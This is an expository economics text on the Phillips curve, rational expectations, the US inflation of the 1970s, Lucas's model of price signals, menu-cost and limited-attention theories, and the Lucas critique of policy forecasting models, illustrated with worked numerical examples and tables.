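The people in the table underestimate inflation by one percentage point every year for five years and never correct for it. Under **rational expectations**, people forecast inflation using everything they know, including what they know about policy, and their forecasts are right on average. They may be wrong in any particular year, but nobody could have predicted the direction of the error from the information the forecasters had.

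Suppose the government announces that it will raise inflation from 2% to 7%, and everyone believes it. They expect 7% from the first day and write it into their pay deals. Inflation is 7%, as expected, so u − u* must be zero and unemployment stays at 5%, without even one year of extra jobs. Bringing inflation back to 2% doesn't raise unemployment either, if people believe that announcement too.

The government might instead announce that it will hold unemployment at 3%. The equation then requires inflation to be one point higher than people expect. But people know this, so they raise their expectations by a point, inflation must rise another point to stay ahead, and so on. No inflation rate can hold unemployment at 3% once everyone understands the policy.

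Friedman drew the same conclusion in the 1974 lecture. A government that follows any fixed rule will not push unemployment away from the natural rate once people know the rule. To do so, it would have to keep inventing new rules and using each one until people caught on. Humphrey (1986), in *The Early History of the Phillips Curve*, treats this as a separate view of the curve, as a purely statistical relationship that policymakers cannot exploit even in the short run.

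This result requires wages and prices to be free to adjust when the policy is announced, as well as rational expectations. If half of all workers signed three-year pay deals last year, the announcement comes too late to change their pay, and higher inflation will reduce their real wages however well they understand it. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) notes that economists later built models with rational expectations in which policy can still stabilise the economy. The effect of a known policy then depends partly on how long contracts last.

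### The United States from 1961 to 1980

The table gives annual averages from the official US statistics on unemployment and consumer prices.

| Year | Unemployment | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| 1962 | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| 1965 | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| 1966 | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| 1969 | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| 1972 | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| 1974 | 5.6% | 11.0% |
| 1975 | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| 1978 | 6.1% | 7.6% |
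| 1980 | 7.1% | 13.5% |

From 1961 to 1969, the figures for inflation and unemployment lie close to a downward-sloping curve. But the last few of those years seem to fit Friedman's argument better than a stable trade-off. Unemployment hardly changed between 1966 and 1969 while inflation nearly doubled, as happens in the worked example when a government holds unemployment below the natural rate.

The Phillips curve stopped holding in the 1970s. Unemployment was about 5.5% in 1962, 1972 and 1974, but inflation was 1%, 3.2% and 11% in those years. In 1980 both unemployment and inflation were higher than in 1961. Friedman gave his address in December 1967, when the old curve still seemed to fit, and Phelps had published a few months earlier. They had predicted the breakdown, which is better evidence for their argument than an explanation after the event would have been.

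But expectations can't fully explain the inflation of the 1970s. Inflation was 5.5% in 1969, and unemployment averaged 6.3% over the next eleven years, well above the assumed natural rate of 5%. According to the equation from the worked example, inflation should have fallen by about seven points and ended below zero. Instead, it rose by eight points. The equation alone would produce that rise only if the natural rate were about 7.75%, higher than actual unemployment in every year except 1975. Doubling a to 1 only brings this down to about 7%. The natural rate may well have risen in the 1970s, but it is hard to believe it rose that much. Something other than low unemployment must have been pushing inflation up.

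### Gordon's test and Sargent's reply

Economists began testing the argument before most of these figures existed. They estimated a version of the equation in which expected inflation has a coefficient, b:

inflation = constant + b × expected inflation − a × unemployment

If b is 1, Friedman and Phelps are right and there is no lasting trade-off. If b is 0, expectations make no difference and the original Phillips curve holds. If b is between 0 and 1, a lasting trade-off exists but is less favourable than it first appears.

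Nobody had a good direct measure of expected inflation, so the economists used a weighted average of past inflation. In 1970 the American economist Robert Gordon estimated b at 0.45, which he described as "very substantially less than 1". He concluded that a country could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation that would eventually stabilize.

Suppose the coefficient in the worked example is 0.45, and inflation is again steady at 2% when unemployment is 5%. If the government holds unemployment at 3%, inflation rises by one point in the first year. This raises expectations by a point, which adds 0.45 points to inflation the next year, then about 0.2, and so on, for a total increase of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.45), or about 1.8 points. The country could keep unemployment at 3% permanently with inflation of about 3.8%, which many governments would accept.

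Thomas Sargent, another American economist, replied in 1971 that the test relied on an unchecked assumption about how people form their expectations. Suppose that inflation tends to drift back to 2%, with an average of 45% of any deviation left after a year. After a year of 6% inflation, people who understand this expect 3.8%, because 2 + 0.45 × 4 = 3.8. They build all of that into their pay deals, so the true value of b is 1. But an economist who assumes that they expect 6% again will find that wages and prices respond to only 45% of each change in past inflation, and so will estimate b at 0.45 and report a trade-off that doesn't exist.

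Relying on that estimate would be a mistake, for much the same reason that Goodhart gave. If the government held inflation at a higher rate, inflation would no longer drift back to 2%. People would stop expecting it to, and the coefficient would rise towards 1. The figure of 0.45 would have described the past accurately only because earlier governments had not tried to use it. Robert Lucas later turned this point into a general critique of policy forecasts.

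Sargent's reply showed that an estimate of b below 1 was compatible with the natural-rate argument, but it did not prove that b was 1, and Friedman was careful not to claim that it did. In 1974 he accepted that nearly every test had found a value below 1. He also pointed out that the estimates changed from one period to another and gave poor forecasts for later years, as one would expect if they measured a short-run relationship.

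Gordon changed his mind, reporting in 1977 that the natural-rate hypothesis was "vindicated by the revisions in the official data", which had raised his estimate to 1. Vansteenberghe points out that Gordon then imposed related restrictions on his equations, so part of what economists had been testing became an assumption. The hypothesis became standard in central banks' models, though it still has critics. Bruegel's *Milton Friedman's "The role of monetary policy" – 50 years later* reports that Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, has asked whether economists should reject it.

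### Did governments choose the inflation?

In the best-known account of the 1970s, economists told governments they could rely on a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Governments chose more inflation to get more jobs, and the trade-off failed once people came to expect the inflation. Friedman told a British audience in 1974 that their recent governments had tried to keep unemployment below the natural rate in this way, and that inflation had risen from 3.9% in 1964 to 16% in 1974. Hall and Hart (2012), in *The Samuelson-Solow Phillips curve and the great inflation*, make a similar case for the United States. They accept that Samuelson and Solow knew the curve could shift, but argue that the 1960 paper helped create the conditions for inflation.

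James Forder, a historian of economics, thinks that this story is largely a myth. In *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve*, he reviewed what economists wrote about the 1960 paper during the 1960s and found that they did not read it as a case for inflation. He argues that its reputation as an influential argument for inflation is a later invention. Schwarzer (2013) takes a middle position in *Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips Curve and the "Menu of Choice"*, finding that Samuelson and Solow did offer a trade-off but were very sceptical about it. Magness is among those who reject the revision, in *Historical Revision and the alleged "myth" of an exploitable Phillips Curve*. Hoover's work on the 1960 paper supports the doubts about how firm its curve was, but Hoover also writes in an encyclopedia entry that the US data of the 1960s encouraged many economists to treat the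 curve as a menu.

Forder seems to be right about the 1960 paper, which ends with clear warnings. But some economists did believe in a lasting trade-off. In 1967 Phelps described the static choice between inflation and unemployment as the conventional approach, if there was one, and named recent examples. Gordon concluded in 1970 that a lasting trade-off existed. That same year, in "The Phillips Curve as a Menu for Policy Choices", the economist Albert Rees considered the objections about expectations and still thought that governments should use the trade-off. These academic writings don't show, though, that a president or a central banker chose higher inflation because of them.

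People revise their expectations when inflation rises, whatever caused it, so the Phillips curve would have shifted in the 1970s even if no government had tried to exploit it. The shift supports Friedman and Phelps in either case, but it is an example of Goodhart's law only to the extent that governments were using the curve to steer the economy.

### A government that learns from its own data

A government can make this mistake even if it doesn't believe the trade-off between inflation and unemployment is permanent. Economists including Sargent, in 1999, and Giorgio Primiceri, in 2006, modelled a government that re-estimates the Phillips curve every year. It fits the curve to the data so far, including the results of its earlier policies, and chooses the policy that looks best on that estimate.

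Imagine such a government in the mid-1960s. Its data show low unemployment in years of higher inflation, so it lets inflation rise to 5%. Unemployment falls at first, but returns to the natural rate once people come to expect 5% inflation. The government now has several years of data with high inflation and ordinary unemployment. It now estimates that higher inflation creates very few jobs, so it brings inflation down.

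The trouble can then start again. After a long period of low and steady inflation, expectations hardly move, so most of the remaining changes in inflation are surprises. Because surprises affect unemployment, the data again show a downward-sloping curve. A government that gives most weight to recent years will wrongly conclude that the trade-off has returned, when the curve has reappeared because the government kept inflation steady.

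Primiceri put more emphasis on officials' mistakes about the natural rate and about how long inflation would last. Officials first thought the natural rate was lower than it was, so they let inflation build up. They then thought that reducing inflation would put a great many people out of work, so they delayed it. These models explain how inflation could rise for over a decade and then fall without anyone having been foolish at the time. Their weakness is that their account of officials' beliefs comes mostly from the data and a model of how officials learned, rather than from what officials said when they made their decisions.

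### Misjudged slack

Officials may instead have understood the natural-rate argument but had the wrong numbers. The economist Athanasios Orphanides argued that they overestimated how much the economy could produce in the 1970s. The **output gap** is the difference between actual output and the output the economy can sustain without changing inflation. If officials overestimate sustainable output, they also overestimate how many workers and factories are idle, and they set policy too loose.

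In the worked example, suppose the natural rate has risen to 6% but officials still think it is 4%. They hold unemployment at 5%, expecting this to reduce inflation by half a point a year. But 5% is a point below the true natural rate, so inflation rises by half a point a year instead. Officials may blame the first few increases on bad luck, and by the time they revise their estimate, people have come to expect higher inflation.

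There is good evidence that such errors were common. Orphanides and Simon van Norden found that later revisions to estimates of the output gap were as large as the gaps themselves. Edward Nelson, then at the Bank of England, found support for Orphanides in the public debate of the 1970s, when many commentators based their advice on over-optimistic estimates of how fast the economy could grow. He noted that Friedman, unusually, did not base his advice on the output gap at all. Better data have not removed the difficulty. In 1997 three American economists calculated a 95% confidence interval of 4.3% to 7.3% for the current natural rate in the United States. With a range that wide, a central bank could not be sure whether unemployment of 5.5% would push inflation up or down.

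### Oil

In the last account, the main cause is **cost-push shocks**, which raise inflation at a given level of output. Oil prices jumped after October 1973 and again in 1979. US inflation peaked at 12% at the end of 1974 and at more than 14% in March 1980, and unemployment was not especially low at either peak.

According to Goutsmedt and colleagues, the American economist Alan Blinder defended this view in the 1980s. He thought that governments had mainly had bad luck, and that critics of the Phillips curve had simply assumed that governments had chosen more inflation. He said that Keynesian economists had quickly added oil prices and similar variables to their equations, and that the Phillips curve then fitted the 1970s much better. Phillips himself had already made an exception for sudden rises in import prices.

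Expectations can keep inflation high after an oil shock ends. Suppose that in the worked example, a shock adds four points to inflation for one year, while unemployment stays at the natural rate of 5%. Inflation jumps from 2% to 6%. The next year the shock is over, but people who expect last year's rate to continue now expect 6%, so inflation stays there until the government accepts higher unemployment or persuades them to expect lower inflation.

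The oil shocks also came too late to explain the start of the rise in US inflation. Inflation went from 1.6% in 1965 to 5.5% in 1969, with unemployment below 4% for most of that time. Those four years are the best American evidence that a government can't hold unemployment very low at a steady rate of inflation. The jumps in inflation in 1974 and 1979–80 are much weaker evidence, because inflation would have risen in those years even if nobody had tried to use the Phillips curve.

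## Prices as signals, and why erratic inflation loses its effect

Friedman's argument about the natural rate of unemployment depends on people mistaking general inflation for an improvement in their own position. Lucas worked out how large that mistake would be for people who make the best use of what they know. His 1972 paper, "Expectations and the Neutrality of Money", set out the full theory. "Some International Evidence on Output-Inflation Tradeoffs", published a year later, gave a simpler version and tested it on data from eighteen countries.

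In Lucas's model, surprise inflation can lose most of its effect on output even if people never learn to predict it. If a government made its surprises completely random, people would still learn that prices in general are erratic, and they would infer little from any single price.

### One price with two possible causes

Suppose a potter expects prices in general to rise by 2% this year and finds that her pots now sell for 7% more. If her price rose because more people want pots, she should make more of them. If all prices have risen by 7%, so have her rent and groceries, and working longer hours would gain her nothing. She sees the price of pots today but learns only later what has happened to other prices.

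Her own price has two parts (in logarithms, so that changes are roughly percentages):

own price = general price level + relative price

She knows from experience how much each part tends to vary. The general price level has variance σ² around what she expected, and the relative price of pots has variance τ². The two parts are independent, so her own price has variance σ² + τ² around what she expected.

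Her own price is 5 points higher than she expected. If both parts follow a normal distribution, her best guess divides those 5 points between the two causes in proportion to their variances. The share she puts down to demand for pots is

θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

and she puts the rest down to general inflation. Suppose that she raises her output by β% for each 1% by which she thinks her relative price has risen. Her output is then θβ times the surprise in her own price, plus its usual trend. Some sellers have strong demand and others weak, so the relative prices cancel out in the average over the whole economy, leaving

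y = θβ(p − expected p) + trend

where y is total output and p is the general price level. Lucas also carried over part of the previous year's deviation from trend, because booms and slumps usually last more than a year.

As in the expectations-augmented Phillips curve, only surprise inflation affects output. But here the size of the effect, θβ, depends on σ², which depends on policy. In the table, τ² is 4 and β is 1.

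| Typical surprise in general prices (σ) | σ² | θ | Extra output from a 5% surprise | Extra output from a typical surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.8 | 4% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 4 | 0.5 | 2.5% | 1% |
| 6% | 36 | 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 100 | 0.04 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

In the first row of the table, a single surprise of 5% raises output by 4%. If the government makes a habit of such surprises, σ² rises and a surprise of the same size has less effect, as the lower rows show. Making the typical surprise larger raises output more only until general prices are as variable as relative prices. Beyond that point, larger surprises produce less extra output. Even these gains don't last, because sellers' expectations are right on average, so surprises that raise output are eventually offset by ones that lower it.

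Erratic inflation also makes prices a less useful guide to what people want. Suppose general prices behave as the potter expected, and the price of pots is 5% higher because more people want them. If she knew this, she would make 5% more pots. In the first row of the table she makes 4% more. In the third row she makes only 0.5% more, because she attributes most of the rise to inflation, and most of the extra customers go without.

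An economist who measured θβ while inflation was steady would get an accurate figure, but it would stop applying once the government relied on it. Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* extended this idea to economic forecasting models in general.

### The eighteen countries

The theory predicts that higher average inflation does not raise average output. Lucas could not test this directly because he measured normal output by fitting a trend to actual output, and deviations from a fitted trend average zero whether or not the prediction is true. He instead tested the theory's prediction about variability.

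He used annual data for 1951 to 1967 from every country with a continuous series in the United Nations yearbook. For each country, he estimated how much of a 1% rise in total money spending showed up as extra output in the same year, with the rest going into prices. In the model this share is θβ/(1 + θβ), so it should be smaller where spending is more erratic. The numbers in the table above give a share of 44% in the first row and 9% in the third.

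| | Average inflation | Standard deviation of spending growth | Share going into output |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2% | 2.5 points | 0.91 |
| United Kingdom | 3% | 1.2 points | 0.67 |
| Sweden | 4% | 2.0 points | 0.29 |
| Argentina | 25% | 12 points | 0.01 |
| Paraguay | 17% | 19 points | 0.02 |

In the United States, nearly all of a rise in spending went into output at first, while in Argentina practically all of it went into prices. The variance of inflation was nearly 300 times as large in Argentina as in the United States, yet output strayed from its trend by about the same amount in both countries. If a stable Phillips curve had held in each, Argentina's output would have varied much more than it did. Lucas concluded that the trade-off "tends to fade away the more frequently it is used, or abused".

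The evidence is weaker than a sample of eighteen countries suggests. Lucas pointed out that the sample contained essentially two kinds of country, with Argentina and Paraguay in one group and the sixteen stable countries in the other. Among those sixteen, the share ranged from 0.29 to 0.91, and its correlation with the variance of spending growth is only about −0.2 in his published figures. Spending was steadier in Sweden than in the United States, but the Swedish share was less than a third of the American one. Lucas also found that his equations fitted considerably worse than economists had come to expect from annual data.

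The theory did less well in a study of one country over time. In the United States, inflation and output growth tended to rise together in the early postwar decades but later tended to move in opposite directions. In *Demand Variability, Supply Shocks and the Output-Inflation Tradeoff*, Froyen and Waud compared three explanations for the change. They concluded that Lucas's mechanism had not played a significant role, but that energy prices and other supply shocks had, as had an effect Friedman proposed, in which variable inflation alters the natural rate itself.

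### Firms that change their prices more often

Lucas's result might also be explained without assuming that anyone is confused. Firms leave their prices unchanged for months at a time because revising them is a nuisance. If spending rises in the meantime, they sell more at the old prices and output goes up. Ball, Mankiw and Romer (1988), in *The New Keynesian Economics and the Output-Inflation Trade-off*, argued that this effect should shrink as average inflation rises. When prices are rising by 20% a year, a price set six months ago is badly out of date, so firms revise their prices more often and a change in spending affects prices sooner.

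A firm whose price is slightly wrong loses very little profit, so even a small cost of revising the price can lead it to wait. If most firms wait, total output can change a good deal, but no single firm takes this into account.

Ball and colleagues put plausible numbers into a model of such firms. With no inflation, firms changed their prices every 28 weeks, and a 1% rise in spending raised output by 0.5% six months later. With 10% inflation, they changed prices every 19 weeks and the effect was 0.3%. With 100% inflation, they changed prices every 6 weeks and the effect almost disappeared. More erratic spending also made firms change their prices more often, so the model explains Lucas's contrast between Argentina and the United States just as well as his own model does.

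The two theories differ on inflation that is high but steady. In Lucas's model, firms are not misled by steady inflation of 20%, and an unexpected rise in spending raises output as much as it would at 2%, because the effect depends only on the variances. In the other theory, firms reprice more often when inflation is high, so the effect on output is smaller at 20% even if inflation is steady. Ball and colleagues therefore estimated the share of a rise in spending that went into output in 43 countries, using data from between 1948 and 1986. They then tested whether average inflation or the variability of spending better explained the differences between countries.

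Their estimates imply that a rise in average inflation from 5% to 10% reduces the share by 0.22, which is large when the average share was 0.24 and the American one 0.67. A similar increase in the variability of spending made almost no difference, and its small effect was in the opposite direction to the one both theories predict. They then compared each country before and after 1972, which removes the influence of any national institution that stayed the same. The share fell more in countries where inflation had risen more, though the estimated effect was about half as large. When they reanalysed Lucas's own figures, the same rise in inflation reduced the share by 0.15, but the individual estimates were hardly larger than their standard errors.

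Countries with high inflation nearly always have erratic spending too. The correlation was 0.92 in this sample, so the test relies on a few countries where the two diverge. In a comment printed with the paper, George Akerlof, Andrew Rose and Janet Yellen called the test weak, although they found the theory plausible. When they used a different formula for the curve relating the share to inflation, the effect of average inflation changed sign and became statistically insignificant.

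They also showed that a similar pattern could appear without a Phillips curve. If output and prices vary independently, output accounts for less of the variation in money spending in countries where prices vary more, even though spending has no effect on output. When they added the variability of inflation to the regression, average inflation no longer mattered. Ball and colleagues replied that this addition made the regression almost true by arithmetic, leaving nothing for average inflation to explain even if their theory was right. That is a fair defence of their test, but the underlying problem affects Lucas's test too.

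Comparisons between countries also leave out other differences between them. Loungani and Razin, for instance, found that the share was smaller in countries with tighter controls on moving capital abroad, after allowing for average inflation and the variability of demand. Records of individual prices are more direct evidence. The economist Stephen Cecchetti found that American magazine publishers changed their newsstand prices more often as inflation rose in the 1970s. This supports the idea that firms reprice more often when inflation is higher, at least in one small industry.

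Both theories predict that surprise inflation has less effect the more a government uses it, but for different reasons. If a government kept inflation high and steady, surprises would keep their effect if Lucas is right, but lose much of it if Ball and colleagues are right. Ball and colleagues' theory also implies that lowering inflation should restore the effect of spending on output. They suggested that the Phillips curve facing the Federal Reserve in the late 1980s might differ from the one it had faced a decade earlier.

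### Why sellers don't look up the inflation rate

The main objection to Lucas's model is that the potter's confusion should not last long. Most countries publish a consumer price index every month, within weeks of collecting the prices. A seller who can't tell general inflation from demand for her own product only has to wait for the figures, yet recessions last for a year or more. Ball and colleagues reported in 1988 that many economists found this confusion an implausible explanation. Akerlof, Rose and Yellen added that the disinflations under Margaret Thatcher in Britain and Paul Volcker in the United States reduced output long after everyone had heard about them.

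Lucas's own estimates point to the same weakness. In the American data, 89% of one year's deviation from trend carried over to the next, and sellers' mistakes about prices do not explain why. The American share of 0.91 is also hard to believe as a measure of confusion. In the model, it implies that θβ is about 10. Since θ cannot exceed 1, sellers would have to raise output by at least 10% for each 1% by which they thought their relative price had risen, far more than most evidence on people's willingness to work suggests.

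Economists who defend a version of the model reply that even free published figures take some effort to find and interpret, and that this effort is hardly worth it when inflation is 2% every year. Weber, Candia and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Tell Me Something I Don't Already Know*. In their model, people always pick up some idea of inflation from the prices they meet in daily life. They can also learn the official figure, which takes a fixed amount of effort. They do so when this is less than the effort of working out as much for themselves, and the official figure saves them more effort when inflation is more variable.

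Lucas's model and limited attention both imply that surprises have less effect where inflation is erratic, but people behave differently in the two accounts. Lucas's potter responds to erratic inflation by ignoring most of the change in her own price. A potter with limited attention responds by looking up the inflation rate, which she can subtract from her price rise to see how demand has changed. The government has just as little influence over her output, but prices remain useful to her.

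### How closely people follow inflation

Attention is hard to observe, so Weber and colleagues measured it by how much people responded to public information. In each experiment, they asked people to forecast inflation over the next year. They then gave a randomly chosen group a public fact, such as the latest inflation rate or the central bank's target, and compared that group's later forecasts with those of people who had been told nothing. People who didn't already know the fact should rely much less on their earlier forecasts after hearing it, while it should make no difference to those who did. The last column of the table gives the reduction in the weight people put on their earlier forecast, where 0% means that they ignored the information and 100% means that they abandoned their earlier view.

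| Who | When | Inflation | Reduction in weight on earlier forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| US households | 2018 | About 2% | About 75% |
| US households | Late 2021 to early 2022 | Above 6% | About 25% |
| Euro-area households | Late 2021 | About 5% | About 20% |
| Euro-area households | Late 2022 | 8.6% | Close to 0% |
| US firms | 2019 | About 2% | 73% |
| US firms | 2023 | About 6% | 52% |
| New Zealand firms | 2014 to 2019 | Never above 2.5% | 35% to 95% |
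| Uruguayan firms | 2018 to 2023 | About 8% | Close to 0% |

An earlier experiment by Alberto Cavallo, Guillermo Cruces and Ricardo Perez-Truglia found a similar difference between Argentina and the United States, but those countries differ in many ways besides inflation. Weber and colleagues followed the same country as its inflation changed, which makes inflation a more convincing explanation. A typical wave included 15,000 to 20,000 American households. The surveys of American firms included only about 300 each, and the difference between 2019 and 2023 was not statistically significant on this measure.

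The most likely explanation for people responding less to information is that more of them already knew the figures. The experiments can't show whether they had looked for the figures or had simply seen more news about inflation. Two other possible explanations, that people had become more confident in their own forecasts or had stopped trusting official figures, do not fit the evidence well. American households were no more certain about future inflation in 2022 than before, and changes in trust in the Federal Reserve did not match changes in the experiments' results.

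American households learned much more about recent inflation than about the Federal Reserve's target. Many people seem to notice the results of a policy without learning what the policy is, which matters for theories in which people react to the policy itself. The experiments measure only what people know, not how much a well-informed firm changes its output or prices.

Attention to inflation may rise suddenly once inflation passes a certain level. Weber and colleagues report that Korenok, Munro and Chen found that in many countries, Google searches for "inflation" increase with the inflation rate only when it is above about 4%. Other findings also suggest that people pay more attention when inflation is high. Bracha and Tang found that when inflation is high, fewer Americans answer "I don't know" when asked about current inflation, and Pfäuti found that people's forecasts respond more strongly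 to their past errors.

If there is a threshold, a government could use small surprises for years with hardly anyone noticing, then lose the effect quickly. American inflation in the 1960s fits this pattern, since it passed 4% between 1966 and 1969, but this is only one episode, and search data do not go back that far. People adapted much faster in 2021. In 2019 the latest inflation figure still strongly influenced American households, but most of that influence had gone by the end of 2021, within a year of the rise in inflation. It recovered slightly in late 2022 as inflation began to fall, so people may stop paying attention again when they no longer need to.

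People who follow inflation closely are harder to fool, but their attention can also make a temporary shock last longer. Danmarks Nationalbank's *Ny viden om danske husholdningers inflationsforventninger* (2026), an analysis of a new monthly survey by Denmark's central bank, cites international studies finding that expectations respond more to the latest inflation when inflation is high and variable. This increases the risk that a rise in inflation will raise expectations, which then push inflation up further. Danish households' expectations have been fairly stable since the survey began in October 2024, and well below the inflation of 2022. But energy prices have risen sharply again since the war in the Middle East disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and households that followed inflation closely in 2022 may be quicker to notice this time.

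## The Lucas critique of policy forecasts

The potter's response to a higher price depends on how erratic policy has made prices in general. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the numbers in the large forecasting models economists used to advise governments depended on policy in the same way.

These models had separate equations for consumption, investment, wages and prices. Lucas summarised them all as

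y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

In this equation, y is the state of the economy in a given period, including such things as output and unemployment. The variables in x come from outside the model, and the government controls some of them, such as tax rates. The ε stands for random shocks. F is the form of the equations, which economists choose in advance, and θ is a list of numbers that they estimate from past data, such as how much of an extra dollar of income people spend. (The θ in the potter's case would be one entry in this list.)

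To compare two policies, an economist runs the model along a future path of x for each and sees which outcome is better. Economists produced long-run Phillips curves this way, by simulating many hypothetical policies and plotting the average inflation and unemployment under each. The method makes sense only if θ stays the same whichever path the government chooses.

Lucas thought it would not, because people base their decisions partly on what they expect, and what they expect depends on policy. He replaced the single equation with two:

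x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

The first equation is the policy rule, which gives the government's response to the state of the economy. The numbers in λ describe the rule, and η is the part of policy that follows no pattern. If a government cuts taxes by 1% of national income for every point that unemployment exceeds 5%, the 1% and the 5% both belong to λ. In the second equation, θ(λ) means that people's behaviour depends on the rule. A new rule therefore affects the economy both by changing taxes and by changing how people respond to them. The older method counts only the change in taxes.

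Lucas described his whole paper as the elaboration of a single syllogism. With one step that he left implicit, it goes like this:

1. The equations of an econometric model consist of people's decision rules, and these are the best rules available to them in their situation.
2. The best decision rule changes systematically when the things people have to forecast start to behave differently.
3. A change of policy makes some of those things behave differently.
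4. Therefore a change of policy systematically changes the equations of the model.

Thomas Sargent explained the idea with football. If the authorities change the offside rule, both teams will play differently, and an analyst who applied the new rule to recordings of old matches would misjudge the effect. Ljungqvist (2018), in *Lucas Critique*, describes the Phillips curve as the classic economic example, in which economists mistook a regression of inflation on unemployment for a trade-off that policymakers could use.

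The implicit third step is the easiest to question. The French economist Edmond Malinvaud argued that people take account of a change in policy only when it affects them directly (Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, 2017, *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*). A new rule for bank reserves, for example, may not change most households' plans. The syllogism also doesn't show how large the changes in θ will be. Franco Modigliani, one of the economists whose models Lucas was criticising, accepted that policy can change the structure of the economy and objected only to how Lucas's followers applied this principle.

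### Why a good forecasting record doesn't help

Lucas praised the models' short-term forecasting record and expected it to improve. Under the older theory, that record would also have been a reason to trust the models' policy advice. The theory treated the parameters θ as fixed, so a model with small errors next quarter must have θ nearly right, and the same values would hold for every later quarter and every policy.

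But forecasters did not behave as if θ were fixed. They ignored data from before 1947, although more data should always improve the estimate of a fixed number. They kept re-estimating their equations, and when an equation's forecasts had been too high or too low for several quarters in a row, they shifted it by the average error. These habits worked well, and Lucas saw no reason to give them up. He pointed out that they make sense if θ drifts a little each period, as in a statistical model that Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had recently proposed. A forecaster who keeps adjusting to the drift can predict the next few months well. Over longer periods the drift accumulates without limit, so the same model cannot reliably predict the economy ten years ahead under any policy.

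Lucas thought some of the drift came from changes in technology, and some from people adapting to changes in what they were trying to forecast. A forecaster can treat both kinds of drift as random and correct for them afterwards, but an adviser can't, because the advice itself may cause the second kind.

His example from consumer spending shows how this happens. Suppose people base their spending on their long-run income, which they estimate from their recent incomes. An economist who relates spending to past incomes will forecast it well as long as incomes keep behaving as they did before. The government then announces that it will permanently pay every household an extra $1,000 a year. People who understand this immediately raise their spending by the full amount. The economist's equation predicts a smaller rise at first because it treats the payment like any other increase in income, and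 such increases might not last. If people value next year's income at 90% of this year's, and halve the weight they give to past income with each year further back, the equation predicts 55% of the actual rise in spending in the first year, 78% in the second and 89% in the third.

In this case the error gradually disappears, but Lucas showed that it can persist forever if the payments keep growing. He also used consumer spending to answer economists who hoped θ would change too slowly to matter over a few quarters. When a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people expect their income to recover, so they cut their spending only a little. The share of after-tax income they spend therefore jumps at once, and the forecast is wrong from the start.

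### The investment tax credit

An investment tax credit lets a firm subtract part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. The United States introduced one in 1962, and in 1967 Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how much such measures raised investment. Lucas considered their work an example of forecasting at its best, but Hall and Jorgenson had treated every tax change as permanent. A government that uses the credit to fight recessions wants firms to see it as temporary, so they buy equipment now instead of later.

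His argument is easier to follow with the example of a $100 machine and a 10% credit. Lucas used a cost of capital of 14% a year and assumed that equipment loses 15% of its usefulness each year. Owning the machine for a year costs its price, plus 14% of that price for tying up the money, minus what the machine is worth at the end of the year.

- With no credit, the firm's outlay comes to $114 and it has a machine worth $85 a year later. The year costs $29.
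- With a permanent credit, the firm pays $90, which comes to $102.60 with the cost of capital. But its used machine is now worth only 85% of $90, or $76.50, because anyone can buy a new one for $90. The year costs $26.10.
- With a credit that will end next year, the firm again pays $90, but next year a new machine will cost $100 and the used one will be worth $85. The year costs only $17.60.

The permanent credit saves the firm $2.90 and the temporary one saves $11.40. When there is no credit but one may come soon, the firm has a reason to wait, because a machine bought today could suddenly lose value.

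Lucas supposed that the credit switches on and off with fixed probabilities that firms know. If it is off this year, the chance that it is on next year is q. If it is on this year, the chance that it stays on is p. Switching the credit on then has a larger effect than the standard estimate by a factor of

[1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)] / (r + δ)

where r is the cost of capital and δ is the rate of depreciation. In his model, the amount of equipment firms want rises in proportion to the fall in the yearly cost, so the same factor applies to investment.

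| What firms know about the credit | Yearly cost while it is off | Yearly cost while it is on | Fall when it comes on | Multiple of the standard estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never offered, but then permanent | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 | 1 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 | 4.5 |
| On and off in alternate years | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 | 6.9 |

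The bottom row is the extreme case, where Lucas rounded the factor to 7. He considered the middle row more realistic. In both cases, an economist who assumed the credit was permanent would greatly underestimate its effect when the government switches it on.

In the middle row, firms face a cost of $30.70 in years without the credit, compared with $29 if the credit had never existed. Over an average cycle of six years, the yearly cost is about $28.50, only slightly less than without the policy. So most of the extra investment in the credit year is investment that firms put off earlier or would otherwise have made later. This is what a government wants in a recession, but the stock of equipment is unlikely to be much larger in the long run.

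Lucas offered these numbers only as orders of magnitude. He assumed that firms reach the stock of equipment they want within a year, and he expected the factor of 4.5 to be somewhat smaller with realistic delays. He also thought it might be impossible to estimate the effect of the actual 1962 credit accurately. The credit was new, so firms had no past pattern to learn the probabilities from, and an economist could only guess what firms believed.

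### Autonomy and the car

Lucas wrote that earlier economists had at least implied nearly everything in his paper, and that the founders of econometrics had anticipated most of his criticisms. In 1938 the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch circulated a memorandum for a conference in Cambridge on the models of Jan Tinbergen, the Dutch economist whose approach to policy Lucas later criticised. According to Goutsmedt and colleagues, Frisch believed that changes in the structure of the economy would seriously undermine Tinbergen's programme. He proposed looking instead for relationships that had what he called autonomy.

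Frisch's compatriot Trygve Haavelmo took up the term and explained it in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944) with the example of speed tests on a car. On a flat, dry road, a driver could find a very accurate relationship between the position of the accelerator pedal and the car's top speed, and use it to drive at any chosen speed. But the driver would learn nothing from it about how the car works, and it could fail as soon as any working part changed. The relationship has little autonomy because it depends on many other things staying the same. The laws of friction are highly autonomous, since they hold for one part of the car whatever happens to the others.

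Haavelmo also defined autonomy more formally. A relationship is more autonomous the larger the share of the economy's plausible structures in which it still holds. If an economist combines several relationships into one, the combination is never more autonomous than its parts and is usually less so, because it fails when any of them fails.

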